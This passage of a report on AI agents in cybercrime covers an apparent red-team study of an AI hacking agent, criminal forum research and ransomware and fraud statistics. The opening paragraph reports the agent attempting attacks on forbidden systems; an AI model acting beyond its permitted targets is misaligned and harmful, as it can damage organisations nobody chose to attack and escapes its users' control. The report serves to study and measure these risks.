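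The agent alone outscored the average person who used it, but it kept working on one outer system and never got further in. People could tell it to drop an unpromising target. Expertise still mattered, since the highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI.

Twelve of the 13 people who reached the internal network with the agent got in through the same application. If criminals who share a model also tend to choose the same routes, some of them will compete for the same victims, and total harm will grow more slowly than the number of attackers. The attempts on forbidden systems suggest a separate risk that a criminal's agent might damage organisations its user never meant to attack.

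Government evaluators also distinguish what AI models can do from the harm they cause. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which commissioned the first RAND study, calls its evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI’s real-world impact". It still sees a growing potential for real risks because models are improving so quickly. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued international warnings of a fast-changing threat after two models made large gains in April 2026.

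### What criminals tell one another

Hughes and colleagues looked for change in online forums where criminals talk. Their main sample contained 97,895 threads that mentioned AI, dating from November 2022 to December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of those.

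In the earlier period, the researchers found that AI mostly replaced web searches and copied code for people who could already program. Beginners got more use from ready-made attack scripts than from AI. The clearest effects were in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which already relied on automation. From January 2026, Claude became a common programming aid, as it did in ordinary software companies. Members discussed agents mainly for dull administrative work and for running bots. Up to mid-2026, the researchers found no empirical evidence of major structural disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime.

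If agents were transforming hacking, the researchers would expect forum members to sell agent services, write guides and boast about results, as they had with earlier tools. They treat the absence of this activity as part of their evidence against such a change. This is reasonable, but the argument is weaker because several agent frameworks are free on GitHub, so nobody needs to buy one on a forum. The study's data also end in the month ARTEX appeared, before most of its growth in the autumn, so they don't cover what happened next.

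The forums are also open to anyone, so the study would miss the most successful criminals if they talk only in private groups. The 2026 sample, however, is tilted towards AI enthusiasts. A language model selected 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read, and they had found earlier that this method favours long discussions of AI-assisted coding. They still did not find that AI had transformed cybercrime.

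### Ransomware and fraud totals

Three counts of ransomware activity reached records in the third quarter of 2026. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 2,830 victims and more active groups. The other counts were 2,760 in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) and 2,627 claimed attacks in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026).

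The rise in the number of groups and victims began too early for AI agents to explain all of it. According to *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026), claimed attacks had already grown by about 50 percent in 2025, when documented criminal use of agents was still rare. Even so, more groups and victims are what one would expect if AI made it easier to become a criminal.

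The way attacks are counted can also create an apparent increase. Analysts rely heavily on the websites where gangs name their victims, and gangs mostly name those who have not paid. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organisations and half pay quickly to stay off the list, leaving 500 names. If only 21 percent pay the following year, the same number of attacks produces 790 names, a rise of 58 percent. The real effect is smaller, because gangs name some victims before they pay. Gangs also sometimes exaggerate their claims.

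Those payment rates come from the security company GuidePoint, which handled 29 ransom negotiations in the quarter, up from 18 a year earlier. Hinton reports that the share of clients who paid fell from 50 percent to just under 21 percent, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. By those figures, about nine clients paid roughly $2.2 million in the earlier quarter, and six paid about $1.9 million in the later one. The criminals' total income from these cases fell even though the number of cases rose by 61 percent. Six payments are too few to establish a trend, but larger datasets also show a decline. Trent cites an estimate from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that ransom payments fell by 8 percent in 2025 to about $820 million.

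Ransom payments can fall even when the harm from attacks does not, because a hospital that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of work and have to rebuild its systems. Ransom figures also leave out much of what agents did in the cases above, such as stealing credentials, copying card details and running up cloud bills.

The FBI's figures on AI-enabled fraud are broader still, because they don't separate agents from chatbots or cloned voices. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI data for 2025 that include more than 22,000 complaints of such fraud, with losses of over $893 million. That is about 5 percent of the $16.6 billion in losses from all cyber-enabled crime reported in the United States in 2024. A case is counted only if someone recognises that AI was involved, which is easier with a fake video than with a stolen password. Some of the frauds counted might also have succeeded without AI.

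Agents could greatly change the work behind an attack and still hardly shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack, because conventional scanners were already exploiting React2Shell within hours. That time is therefore a weak test of agents' effect, even though speed is the advantage that investigators most often attribute to them.
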